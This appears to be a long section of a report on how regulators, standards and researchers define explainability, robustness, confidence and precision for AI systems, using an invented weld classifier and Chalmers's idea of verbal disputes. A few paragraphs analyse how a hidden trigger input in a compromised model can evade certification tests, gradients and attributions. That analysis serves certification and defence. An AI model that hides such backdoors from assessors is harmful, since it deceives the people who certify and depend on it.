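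Practitioners often have no principled way to choose between conflicting scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), then ran an online study in which data scientists compared conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict. The study was small, but it suggests two competent teams could send an assessor different explanations of the same model.

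*Position* (2026) argues that an explanation's stability is a property of the model and the attribution method together. It proposes that medical device makers name their attribution method in regulatory submissions, so that changing the method later counts as changing the product. This would stop a supplier from trying six methods and submitting the most flattering map. But it wouldn't show that the chosen method suits the question. A supplier committed to Shapley values would still submit the same scores whether a checker needs one defect or two.

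### Whether the scores depend on the trained model

A heat map can look convincing and still have little to do with what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Maps from plain gradients changed when the parameters did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, changed little when they randomised the upper layers, even though this destroyed the network's ability to classify. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any trained model. On a weld photograph, such a program would trace the seam and any crack, and an inspector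 might well find the result persuasive.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can score very well. For example, a method that drew random dots each time would produce a different map after every change to the parameters. They also found that strongly active parts of a network tend to stay influential after randomisation, so a good method's map shouldn't change completely. An assessor can use the test to reject a method, but not to rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes this kind of check among the evidence for using an attribution.

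Shakhovska and colleagues recently tested how a classifier's attributions change when it has less training data. They trained it to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, then measured how far its overall pattern of attributions moved from a reference pattern. The distance was 0.13 with 4,000 training messages and 0.33 with 300. With 300 messages, conformal coverage was still 0.91, above the target of 0.90, so a coverage test would not have detected the change. When they applied one SHAP measure to five kinds of model, the pattern moved in all of them, by 0.14 for logistic regression and by about 0.33 for models built from decision trees.

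These results show that the attributions respond to what the model learned, as the randomisation test requires, but not that the models trained on less data based their predictions on worse evidence. If two words nearly always appear together, one model may rely on the first and another on the second, and both may predict equally well. An engineer would have to know whether the words will keep appearing together in future messages before calling either model unsound.

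### Information for a particular person

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give a human "understandable, reliable, and relevant information", with suitable detail and timing, on how an application produces its results. The definition does not mention attribution. A heat map can therefore be an explanation for a developer even if it is useless to a pilot.

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. It should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. The methods EASA suggests include saliency maps and local surrogates. Operational explainability is for people who use the system at work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

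Mehmeti and Gigante (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, count three kinds of explainability in EASA's work because they separate developers from the people who later govern and maintain a system. EASA groups these two together, reasoning that both want a very detailed view of how the model works. The finer division has practical value, however, because an investigator may have months and a recording of one flight, while a developer has the training data and can change the model.

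EASA proposes five attributes for operational explanations: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. An explanation is relevant if its recipient can use it to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. Mehmeti and Gigante's assistant for air traffic controllers uses saliency maps to show which inputs, such as position, speed and heading, most influenced its decision. A high score for heading might help a developer notice that the assistant neglects speed. A controller with a few seconds to accept a turn probably needs to know that two aircraft would pass too close without the turn. EASA's examples of useful content include the weight the system gave to each factor, which attribution scores can supply, as well as the system's goal and the context it considered.

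The definition depends on the audience, so the explanations required depend on what the AI does. EASA sees no need for new operational explanations when AI improves a tool without changing how people work with it, but an assistant that proposes a diversion to the crew does need them. A fully autonomous flight has no end user and so no operational explainability. The people on board would not count as end users, even though they depend on the system. EASA still expects developers and authorities to need explanations at every level.

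Under explainability, EASA also asks applicants to provide an indication of confidence in each output, to monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain, and to record data for later investigation. Few attribution specialists would call these explanations, but investigators need the inputs and outputs stored in a crash-protected recorder to explain an accident. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) takes a broader view still, combining explainability with transparency as the information people need about a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs.

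The EU's AI Act also requires different information for different people. According to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), providers of high-risk systems must document the system's logic and interpretability and tell users how to interpret its outputs. For some systems that support decisions, such as credit scoring, the organisation using the system must give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A person refused a loan needs to know what to contest, and could not learn that from a list of parameters in the technical file.

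The car industry emphasises causes. Priyadershi (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, searched four safety publications for clauses that call for explanatory evidence, explicitly or by implication. One of them, ISO/PAS 8800, treats explainability as a safety-related property. It lists counterfactual analysis, which identifies what would have to be different for the result to change, as one analysis technique. For the weld with two defects, the counterfactual answer is "remove both", which neither the scores of 0 and 0 nor the scores of 1/2 and 1/2 show. Priyadershi also points out that safety standards describe outcomes without prescribing methods, so an engineer needs judgement to turn their wording into a test.

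### Explainability, interpretability and two kinds of reason

In its 2023 risk management framework, NIST separates explainability from interpretability. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability concerns what an output means in light of the system's purpose. For the weld checker, an explanation might trace the rejection to a dark line in one corner of the photograph. An interpretation would add that the line is a crack, which may make the joint fail under load. An engineer could have the explanation without the interpretation, for example if the map highlights a region that means nothing to a welder.

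ISO/IEC (2025) declined to make this distinction in TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability methods. They define explainability as the property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, and they note that some people call the same thing interpretability. They made no distinction because a supplier may have to comply with rules that use either word. They do distinguish an explanation, reasons expressed so that people can understand them, from an interpretation, the understanding a person reaches.

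More importantly, the specification distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale is the information the system based its decision on. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. ISO/IEC allow an explanation to contain either.

Suppose a checker has learned to reject photographs marked "station 4" because that station produced many of the bad welds in its training data. It now rejects a weld from station 4 that also has a crack. "Rejected because of the crack" is a justification, since a crack is enough reason to reject a weld, but the rationale is the station mark. An operator who receives only the justification will handle this weld correctly but may then trust the checker when it rejects a sound weld from the same station. EASA asks for information on how the application produced its result, which excludes the justification.

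ISO/IEC also define behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's decisions. Engineers could measure it, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a rationale from a justification. For example, the checker might reject 20 of 100 test welds, and those 20 might be the only welds with cracks and the only ones from station 4. "It rejects cracked welds" and "it rejects welds from station 4" would both predict all 100 verdicts, so both explanations would have a behavioural accuracy of 100 percent. The engineer would need to test a sound weld from station 4, or a cracked one from another station, to find out which is true.

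In its defence list, the TAID Working Group cites an older ISO/IEC vocabulary, 22989, which defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. The list's explainability entry also includes data provenance, or where the data came from, which is useful to an army that buys a target classifier and wants to know whose images trained it. But ISO/IEC TS 6254 treats data sources as a matter of transparency, which it places outside explainability, so whether data records count as evidence of explainability depends on the definition the customer uses.

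| Material supplied with the weld checker | EASA, operational | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | TAID list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate heat map that the operator can't read | Not an explanation | Not an explanation for that operator | Unclear, as the entry names no audience |
| Readable reason that the checker did not use | Not an explanation | Explanation, as a justification | Not an explanation |
| Record of where the training images came from | At most one part | Transparency | Part of explainability |

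The TAID Working Group lists interpretability separately from explainability, but defines it as "comprehensibility, explainability, or understandability", so the two entries overlap. It names LIME as a metric for interpretability, but LIME's scores of 0.5 and 0.5 for the weld describe the contributions of the two defects, not how well anybody understands the checker. For explainability, the group suggests a more suitable metric, the relevance of a piece of information to answering a fixed set of basic questions. The result would depend heavily on who writes the questions.

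### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Mattioli and colleagues at Confiance.ai call explainability a qualitative attribute and state that "there are no unified methods or scales" for evaluating it. One way to assess explanations is to give them to some people, withhold them from others, and compare how well the two groups do.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran such experiments with 3,800 participants for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). The participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. People who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, which ISO/IEC call simulatability. But they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely, and people who could see a formula were worse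 at correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. The short formula therefore helped people understand the model but didn't help them use it, which is the difference between simulatability and EASA's idea of relevance.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem, that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission test questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement over showing the AI's confidence.

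A trial closer to the weld checker had a better result. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 48 factory workers to each inspect 200 images of electronic products. All the workers received a quality score from an AI, and some also received a heat map of suspected defects. The heat maps raised balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good and faulty products judged correctly, by 7.7 percentage points. In a second experiment, in which 113 radiologists each assessed 50 chest X-rays, the gain was 4.7 points.

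*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions when it lets a person check the answer, which probably explains the difference. A heat map over a solder joint shows the worker where to look to see whether the joint is faulty. A price formula gives a buyer no similar way to check the price. The trials also differed in their participants and tasks, so this comparison doesn't prove the point, but it gives a plant good reason to run its own trial before it counts heat maps as a safety measure. That trial should use the plant's own inspectors and include some errors deliberately added to the model's output.

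A trial of this kind measures usefulness, but an explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. *Position* describes a framework that researchers affiliated with the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2025. The framework assesses explanations for consistency when the input changes, plausibility given known facts, fidelity to the model's mechanism and usefulness to clinicians. If the weld checker relies on the station mark, a heat map that highlights the mark will score well on fidelity and badly on plausibility, while one that highlights the crack will do the reverse. Averaging the scores would hide this conflict, but an engineer who saw them separately would know something was wrong with the model.

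### The case for certifying without explanations

Some researchers would leave explanations out of the decision to approve a system. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2018 interview with *Wired* that regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform. Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter, who developed the idea behind TÜV Austria's statistical scheme, argued in 2023 that trustworthiness depends above all on correct statistical testing on random samples from a precisely defined domain. The FAA's list of characteristics for a trained model also omits explainability.

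The philosopher Alex John London made the strongest argument for this position in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. They have also had convincing theories for treatments that proved useless or harmful in later trials. On this view, a plausible explanation of how something works is weaker evidence than a good trial, and a regulator who requires such an explanation may reject the more reliable product. For example, if one weld checker misses one bad weld in a thousand and another misses five but supplies heat maps, a requirement for explanations would favour the worse checker unless inspectors caught at least four of its five misses.

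EASA is less opposed to this than its emphasis on explainability suggests. It calls learning assurance a prerequisite and considers explainability impractical without prior confidence in a system's performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that applicants who can't fully understand a model's logic are expected to take other safety measures against the remaining risk.

The usual reply to London's argument is that tests can't cover every case. *Explainable AI* (2026) concedes that a perfect model would need no explanation for certification, since it would never fail, but no finite test can show that a model is perfect. The paper compares explanations to structural inspection, which covers how a thing is built as well as how it has performed. Attribution can show whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on coincidences in its data.

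Zech and colleagues found such a coincidence in 2018 while studying networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify which hospital system an image came from, and pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than in others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals. Heat maps helped the researchers see that markings in the corners of the images were influencing the result. Tests at other hospitals were enough to show the loss of accuracy, so a supporter of London's view could count this as a success for testing. The heat maps showed the developers what to fix, and might have revealed the problem before anyone had images from a second hospital.

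Shakhovska and colleagues state the reply as a theorem. Their two models agree on every prediction in the certification data, like the two weld checkers with an infrared channel that reads zero throughout certification. In their numerical check, the models had identical accuracy, calibration and coverage, but a measure of explanation fidelity was 1 for the sound model and below 0.19 for the compromised one. When the hidden input became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41. They conclude that certification against such failures requires evidence of how a model reaches its decisions.

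Not every explanation supplies that evidence. Suppose the compromised checker adds 3v to its score, where v is the infrared reading. In every certification photograph, v is 0, which is also the natural baseline. Occlusion therefore replaces 0 with 0 and gives the infrared channel an attribution of 0 in both checkers, as do Shapley values. A gradient reveals the difference, because the score's rate of change with respect to v is 3 in the compromised checker and 0 in the other. Shakhovska and colleagues state their theorem for gradients of this kind, so it does not support a rule that accepts any attribution method.

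A gradient check can also miss a fault that is slightly better hidden. For example, the faulty checker could add 3vw, where w is a second channel that is also 0 during certification. The term's rate of change is 3w with respect to v and 3v with respect to w, so both rates are 0 during certification. The two checkers agree on every prediction and gradient in the certification data, but differ when both channels are nonzero. The argument that Shakhovska and colleagues use against certifying predictions therefore also applies to certifying gradients at the same inputs.

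An assessor who can send inputs to a closed model and see its score can detect this failure by setting v to 0.1 and watching the score rise by 0.3. Shakhovska and colleagues infer that, within the theorem's limits on information, nobody can certify a model against this failure before deployment without access to its internals, but the theorem does not cover tests on inputs outside the certification sample. Trying to prove formally that the verdict holds for every possible infrared reading would also expose the fault, without explaining anything.

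Deliberate experiments also have limits. If a saboteur hid a trigger in one pattern of 40 on-or-off pixels, an assessor would have about 1.1 trillion patterns to try. For that kind of sabotage, inspecting the model's internals or controlling who can alter it is more likely to work than running more tests or producing more heat maps. The infrared channel is easier to deal with because the sound checker doesn't use it. The developer can search the certification data for inputs that never vary and disconnect them before the system goes into service.

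## Which differences are verbal and which are real

Two engineers can read the same test report on a weld checker and disagree about whether the checker is robust. They may want different things from the checker, or want the same things but define "robust" differently. It is often hard to tell which from the way they argue.

### Chalmers's test

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about how to describe them. In his best-known example, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel also moves round it, always keeping the trunk between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. The dispute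 ends once people separate these two meanings.

To test a dispute, the parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence from the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they find one, at least part of the dispute is real; otherwise it was probably verbal. Chalmers also describes a version for disputes about definitions. Each definition gets its own label, such as robust₁ and robust₂, and the parties check whether they disagree about anything that is robust₁ or robust₂. For a machine learning requirement, the replacement sentence has to give the conditions, the result and the pass mark, because a sentence without them can hide the same disagreement.

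Chalmers offers this as a heuristic. The replacement sentence may contain another disputed word, such as "foreseeable", which the parties then have to remove too. He also accepts that a few concepts may be so basic that no other words can express the dispute. "Acceptable risk" may be nearly that basic, but "robust" and "explainable" are not.

### An invented weld classifier

The weld classifier W and all the results and requirements in this table are invented. W's supplier developed it at one plant, where it classifies 97 percent of welds correctly, and a buyer wants to use it at a second plant.

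| Test of W | Result | Required | Definition that relies on the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs for which no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the verdict | 96% | 95% | Robustness as unchanged output | Pass |
| Accuracy at the second plant | 86% | 95% | Robustness as maintained performance | Fail |
| Calibration error at the first plant | 0.02 | 0.05 or less | Confidence as a calibrated probability | Pass |
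| Rejected welds for which two attribution methods rank the same region first | 55% | 80% | Explainability as input attribution, if the scores must not depend on the method | Fail |
| W's errors that inspectors catch, without and with heat maps | 60% and 75% | Gain of 10 points | Explainability as information a person can use | Pass |

The supplier's engineer calls W robust because of its 96 percent result, but the buyer's engineer disagrees because W gets 140 of every 1,000 welds wrong at the second plant. If they drop the word "robust" and state both results in full, each accepts the other's statement.

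They should then ask whether W can go into service at the second plant as it is. If both answer no, they were arguing only about a word. But the supplier's engineer may answer yes, because the agreed operational design domain never included that plant's lighting. Then they disagree about which conditions W must handle, and no definition of "robust" will settle that. As Chalmers stresses, the same sentence, such as "W is robust", can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another.

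Disagreements about "confidence" can also be verbal. Suppose the supplier reports a calibration error of 0.02, and an assessor replies that she has little confidence in W because all the photographs came from one week's production. Both can be right, because the supplier is describing W's scores, while the assessor means that one week's welds may not represent a year's. They may still have a real disagreement about how many weeks of photographs are enough evidence.

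The second plant gives the assessor another reason for caution. If W's average score there is 0.96 and its accuracy is 0.86, its calibration error is at least 0.10 however engineers choose the bins. The error is the weighted average of the gaps between score and accuracy in each bin, and that average can't be smaller than the overall gap.

A developer who wants attributions that don't depend on the method would fail W on explainability, while a plant manager who wants inspectors to catch more errors would pass it. Someone applying EASA's definition would need more evidence, because the trial suggests the heat maps are relevant to inspectors but doesn't show they are reliable. All three can accept both results if the word "explainable" is left out.

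They may still dispute whether the 95 percent requirement applies to W alone or to W and the inspectors together. W makes 140 errors per 1,000 welds at the second plant, so it fails on its own. If inspectors check every verdict and catch 60 percent of the errors, 56 remain, and W and the inspectors together are right on 94.4 percent of welds, which still falls short. With heat maps, the inspectors catch 75 percent of the errors, 35 remain, and the combined accuracy of 96.5 percent meets the requirement.

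This calculation assumes that inspectors never overturn a correct verdict. If the heat maps led them to overturn 2 percent of the 860 correct verdicts, accuracy would fall to 94.8 percent and the station would fail. Anyone who relies on inspectors to correct the model's errors has to measure how often they miss an error and how often they overturn a correct verdict.

### Three meanings of "precision"

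Some documented differences disappear when people stop using the disputed word. One example is "precision". The FAA uses it to mean agreement with the expected output, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, while machine learning engineers use it to mean the share of positive predictions that are correct. In metrology, it means how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under specified conditions, according to the entry *2.15 measurement precision* in JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement.

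These meanings can lead to opposite rankings of the same two gauges. In an invented example, gauges A and B each estimate the depth of the same 5 mm weld from an image five times. Gauge A reads 5.59, 5.59, 5.60, 5.61 and 5.61 mm. Gauge B reads 4.6, 4.7, 5.0, 5.3 and 5.4 mm. A metrologist would call A much more precise, because its readings have a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, compared with 0.35 mm for B. In the FAA's sense, B is more precise, because its readings differ from the expected value of 5 mm by 0.28 mm on average, compared with 0.60 mm for A.

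If the plant rejects welds shallower than 4 mm and A always reads 0.6 mm too deep, A rejects only welds shallower than 3.4 mm. All of those welds are bad, so A's precision in the machine learning sense is 1.0, even though it passes every bad weld between 3.4 and 4 mm.

JCGM notes that people sometimes use "measurement precision" erroneously to mean accuracy, and a strict metrologist might say the same of the FAA's usage. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* uses a separate word, trueness, for a method's ability to give a true result. But this disagreement is only about vocabulary. An FAA engineer and a metrologist can agree that gauge A repeats its readings well and reads 0.6 mm too deep, and neither would approve it for a 4 mm limit.

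Removing the word can also reveal a hidden question. The FAA compares the model's output with the expected output in the data, which may itself be wrong. If the people who labelled the data used a depth probe that also read 0.6 mm too deep, A would match their labels almost perfectly. An assessor therefore needs to know how the labels were made as well as how closely the model matches them.

A single document can contain more than one of these meanings of "precision". The European Defence Agency's list of trustworthiness properties defines repeatability as a kind of "measurement precision", with standard deviation as its metric. The list's entry on data balance uses "precision" to mean how accurately a classifier predicts a particular class.

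Chalmers points out that agreement can be verbal too. A buyer and a supplier may both sign a requirement for "precision of at least 0.95" when the buyer means few false alarms and the supplier means agreement with the labels. This is probably more dangerous than an open dispute, because neither has a reason to check what the other means until the test results arrive.

### The same test under different names

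Organisations also create verbal differences by classifying similar tests under different attributes. The FAA uses "sensitivity" for how much a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. EASA covers this under stability, and Confiance.ai under robustness. Engineers usually want this kind of sensitivity to be low. Medical statisticians use "sensitivity" for what machine learning engineers call recall, which doctors want to be high.

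The European Defence Agency lists five metrics for reliability: calibration, resistance to adversarially altered inputs, performance on data like the training data, performance on slightly different data, and the ability to recognise very different data. Its metrics for robustness include introducing errors and simulating attacks, but not calibration. A supplier could therefore file one attack test under reliability, robustness or both. If the supplier filed it under both and a buyer averaged the two scores, the test would count twice.

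Two other classifications put robustness under reliability. ISO/IEC (2023) makes it a sub-characteristic there in its quality model for AI systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study of 14 AI models working as agents, lists it there alongside consistency, predictability and safety. If everyone agrees that W must withstand altered inputs, and how large the alterations can be, then how robustness is classified doesn't change what W has to do.

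The heading does matter if people draw conclusions from it. Someone who reads that W is "reliable" may assume that a system that does well on one of the five metrics will probably do well on the others. The defence list took those metrics from CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, which reports a Stanford team's tests of more than 500 models. The models had to recognise animal species, classify cancer in medical images or identify land use from satellite pictures. Almost every change to training improved only one metric. For example, adding edited copies of the training images affected performance on slightly different data, but did not clearly improve calibration or the ability to recognise very different data.

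Pre-training was the main exception. Models that first learned a loosely related task and then the task at hand did better across the reliability metrics, though they did slightly worse on data like the training data. Their combined score was more than 10 percent higher than that of models trained from scratch. The metrics can therefore improve together, but a buyer can't assume that they have. CSET advise against treating reliability or robustness as a single, easily measured property.

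Researchers at Princeton University found a similar split within what many people would call confidence. Recent AI agents had become noticeably better calibrated, but their ability to tell which tasks they would solve had followed different trends on different benchmarks, and in some cases had got worse. A single "confidence" score could therefore hide a decline in that ability.

### When a verbal difference still has to be settled

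Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. Chalmers makes an exception for laws, contracts and promises, where the meaning of a word can decide whether someone has met an obligation. If W's contract requires only that "the classifier shall be robust", the two engineers may agree on every result and still need a court to decide who pays for the repairs.

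For that reason, a verbal dispute is easiest to settle before anyone signs the contract. The buyer and supplier of W could replace "robust" with the two sentences about small changes and the second plant, each with its own pass mark. Regulators can do something similar while a rule is still a draft. The comment period on EASA's first proposed AI rules closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

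### The disagreements that remain

People can replace every disputed word with a full sentence and still disagree about which changes a model must withstand. The buyer of W wants it to work under the second plant's lamps, while the supplier may be willing to guarantee it only under the first plant's. Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how often the lighting differs and how many more errors result. The rest is about who should pay for collecting labelled photographs and who should bear the risk of not having them. The Stanford results make it harder to compromise by testing only one convenient change, since a model that withstands one change may fail under another.

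People can also disagree about which changes to test before approval and which to leave to monitoring, because they have different views of how W will fail and how quickly anybody will notice. The FAA expects the developer of a model that no longer learns in service to consider, before approval, the conditions it will meet throughout the product's life. If conditions later depart from that range, the FAA would deal with the change under the aircraft's continuing safety programme. Someone who accepts this division can approve W for known lighting and rely on monitoring for the rest, but someone who thinks monitoring would detect a failure only after bad welds had left the plant will want more changes tested in advance.

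Another disagreement is over whether evidence about how developers made a model can replace evidence about the finished model, or vice versa. A supplier might have lost all of W's training records even though W passes every test. One engineer would approve W, because two copies of a model with the same parameters behave identically on the same hardware, whatever their history. Another would refuse, because the tests cover only a sample of welds and the records might have shown that the sample was misleading. For example, if 300 of the 1,000 test photographs had also been in the training set and W classified all 300 correctly, its accuracy on the other 700 would be 95.7 percent, compared with 97 percent on all 1,000.

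The FAA's concern that the draft aviation standard emphasises process over the deployed model reflects the first engineer's view. EASA leans towards the second engineer's, holding that a machine learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". The behaviour does come from the data and learning process, but that doesn't show how much an assessor can learn from the process that more tests would not reveal. Records help a great deal with duplicate photographs, for example. But good records can't compensate for poor results, and W would still get 140 welds in 1,000 wrong at the second plant even if it were perfectly documented.

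The parties may also disagree about whether a person has to understand the output. The FAA want pilots to have a solid understanding of an automated system's modes, operation and malfunctions, but list the explainability of AI as a topic for research. EASA want people to have information on how a system produces its results. An inspector could know that W often fails on shiny steel, which is the kind of understanding the FAA want, without knowing why W rejected a particular weld.

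Asking each party to choose between two products would show what they disagree about. The first is W with its heat maps and inspectors, which gets 96.5 percent of welds right. The second is a classifier that gives no reasons but gets 99 percent of the same welds right. Someone who chooses the classifier values explanations because they reduce errors, so a better trial could change their mind about when to require them. Someone who chooses W may think that a worker responsible for a verdict is entitled to a reason for it, and data on error rates would not settle that question.

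## Why the definitions diverge

EASA and the FAA both certify aircraft, yet they use "confidence" for different things. Confiance.ai's "robustness" is close to EASA's "stability", although both deal with trained models. Definitions may differ because of the work people do, the thing they describe, the field they come from, the lack of an agreed measure or the remit of their committee. Several of these causes may operate at once, but each would produce a different pattern of agreement, so evidence can help to tell them apart.

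### Five explanations

A designer, an assessor and an operator need different things from a definition. The designer of a weld checker can use a local definition of robustness because a failed test identifies one photograph and one change to it. An assessor who didn't build the checker needs a claim that covers its whole operating domain and that an outsider can verify. An operator looking at one weld on the screen needs to know whether to check it again. If each group writes definitions for its own purposes, the definitions will differ as long as the jobs differ, even though no group has made a mistake.

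Definitions also differ because people apply the same word to different things. For example, the invented classifier W failed the 95 percent requirement at the second plant on its own but met it together with inspectors who had heat maps. Whether "robust" fits therefore depends on whether it describes the model or the inspection station. In *Achieving AI Trustworthiness in Industry*, Petrova, Kozhuharova and Mayer look for robustness in a factory's technical infrastructure and want companies to establish trustworthiness for the organisation as well as the product.

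Most of these terms are older than the AI systems they now describe. In 2004 Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr published a taxonomy of dependable computing that defines robustness as dependability despite faults from outside the system. Metrologists, lawyers and machine learning researchers brought their own meanings, as the three uses of "precision" show. Quality and risk management are also separate traditions, with different ISO standards. Mattioli and colleagues explain that a quality engineer tries to raise the chance of meeting stakeholders' expectations, while a risk manager tries to lower the chance of failing to meet them.

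The lack of an agreed measure could matter as much as the other reasons the definitions differ. If no measurement would show the difference between two wordings, two committees can keep using both.

Finally, a committee's remit limits how broadly it can define a word. For example, the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 does not cover information security, so the aviation committee had little reason to include resistance to attackers in its definition of robustness.

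| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Different jobs | Assessors in different countries agree with each other more than with designers at home |
| Different objects | Definitions agree once people describe the same object |
| Inherited vocabularies | Definitions follow discipline, whatever the job or country |
| No agreed measure | Terms with a standard measure have stable definitions |
| Committee remits | The same people accept different definitions in different committees |

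### People with the same job

The closest test of whether people's jobs explain their different definitions concerns "safety" and "risk" instead of robustness. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares rules on automated driving from the UN, the EU, Germany and the UK. The rules' writers had much the same job and were regulating the same technology. None of the texts defines safety or risk, so Nolte and colleagues inferred the meanings from context. They called a notion of safety absolute if it allows no risk, and relative if it accepts a sufficiently low risk.

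The UN, EU and UK rules use a relative notion of safety, while the German implementing regulation uses both a relative and an absolute one. One of its paragraphs requires the authority to revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", a standard that no car on a public road could meet. Another accepts the general risk typical of local traffic. The UN and EU rules also define functional safety differently, although the EU text closely follows the UN text. The UN definition covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The EU definition omits those words, so Nolte and colleagues read it as covering hazards from any source.

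These results count against the jobs explanation. Engineering standards define safety as freedom from unreasonable or unacceptable risk, so the UN and EU regulators agree more closely with car designers than with parts of the German regulation. Nolte and colleagues find absolute notions of safety in everyday and legal dictionaries and in German jurisprudence, which suggests that inherited vocabulary matters more than jobs do. However, the UK act, also a legal text, requires only "an acceptably safe standard". Four sets of rules are also too few to establish a pattern, especially when one derives from another and a single team inferred all the meanings.

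If jobs determine definitions, designers in different industries should agree as well. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, from fields including telecommunications, defence, cars and banking. They report that the interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does it consistently and does nothing else.

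The interviewees disagree about how to judge a system. Some look at its results in use, and others at whether developers validated it in stages. Some accept that outputs vary and ask whether they stay within an agreed margin. Others treat the model itself as untrustworthy and rely on the architecture around it.

Of the three architects interviewed, those in telecommunications and cars relied mainly on staged validation, while the one in defence was willing to let software agents try 100 times until a result came within the margin of error. The same team interviewed all three, so a difference between interviewers doesn't explain the contrast. Bosch and colleagues think each approach suits a particular combination of system, industry and organisation, in which case job title explains little of the difference.

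The study can't show how common each approach is, because the researchers chose interviewees for variety. Some of the agreement on meaning may also come from how they summarised the answers. A payments specialist included privacy and compliance, and an insurance specialist named data leakage. The defence architect wanted small changes in input to cause only small changes in output, which is how EASA defines stability.

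### One model and one discipline

Definitions of robustness can differ even when the object is the same. Tocchetti and colleagues, who set out to reconcile the terms researchers use around robustness, report a general definition under which a model is robust if its performance is insensitive to errors in its own parameters. But the two main branches they describe, adversarial and natural robustness, mostly concern changes to inputs.

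The small classifier from earlier, which answers "good" when 2a − b is positive, shows that this matters. At the point (1, 1), its answer doesn't change as long as each input moves by less than 1/3. If the inputs stay fixed but each of the parameters, 2 and 1, may be wrong by up to t, the lowest possible result is (2 − t) − (1 + t), or 1 − 2t, which reaches zero at t = 1/2. If the classifier must tolerate changes of up to 0.4, it is therefore robust to errors in its parameters but not to changes in its inputs. Two engineers discussing this same trained model can disagree about whether it is robust.

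A survey by Tocchetti and colleagues partly tests the idea that definitions depend on discipline. In July 2022 they ran 156 queries in four databases and collected about 100,000 records. They removed duplicates and older papers, which left 35,800, then read the abstracts and kept 1,800. They analysed 560 papers, summarised about 370 and concluded that robustness was ill-defined.

The survey excluded papers that required expertise in fields such as healthcare, and papers on subjects such as signal processing that use "robustness" in another sense, so it can't compare disciplines. It does show that machine learning authors disagree even about a word as basic as "performance", which they used to mean accuracy, robustness, running time or precision.

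Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, found similar disagreement in a narrower field. Between December 2023 and September 2024 they interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing models, ten in industry and five at universities. Seven considered "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable, and the others distinguished them. Ten associated explainability with why a model gave a particular output, and ten associated interpretability with the model's internal workings. This nearly reverses NIST's usage, in which explainability concerns a system's mechanisms and interpretability concerns what an output means.

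Interviewees from industry used simpler and more consistent terms than the researchers did, which gives some support to the idea that definitions differ because people's jobs differ. The support is weak because there were only five researchers, and Dhaini and colleagues give no figures for how consistent each group was. None of the 15 interviewees was a regulator, so the interviews can't show whether assessors agree with each other.

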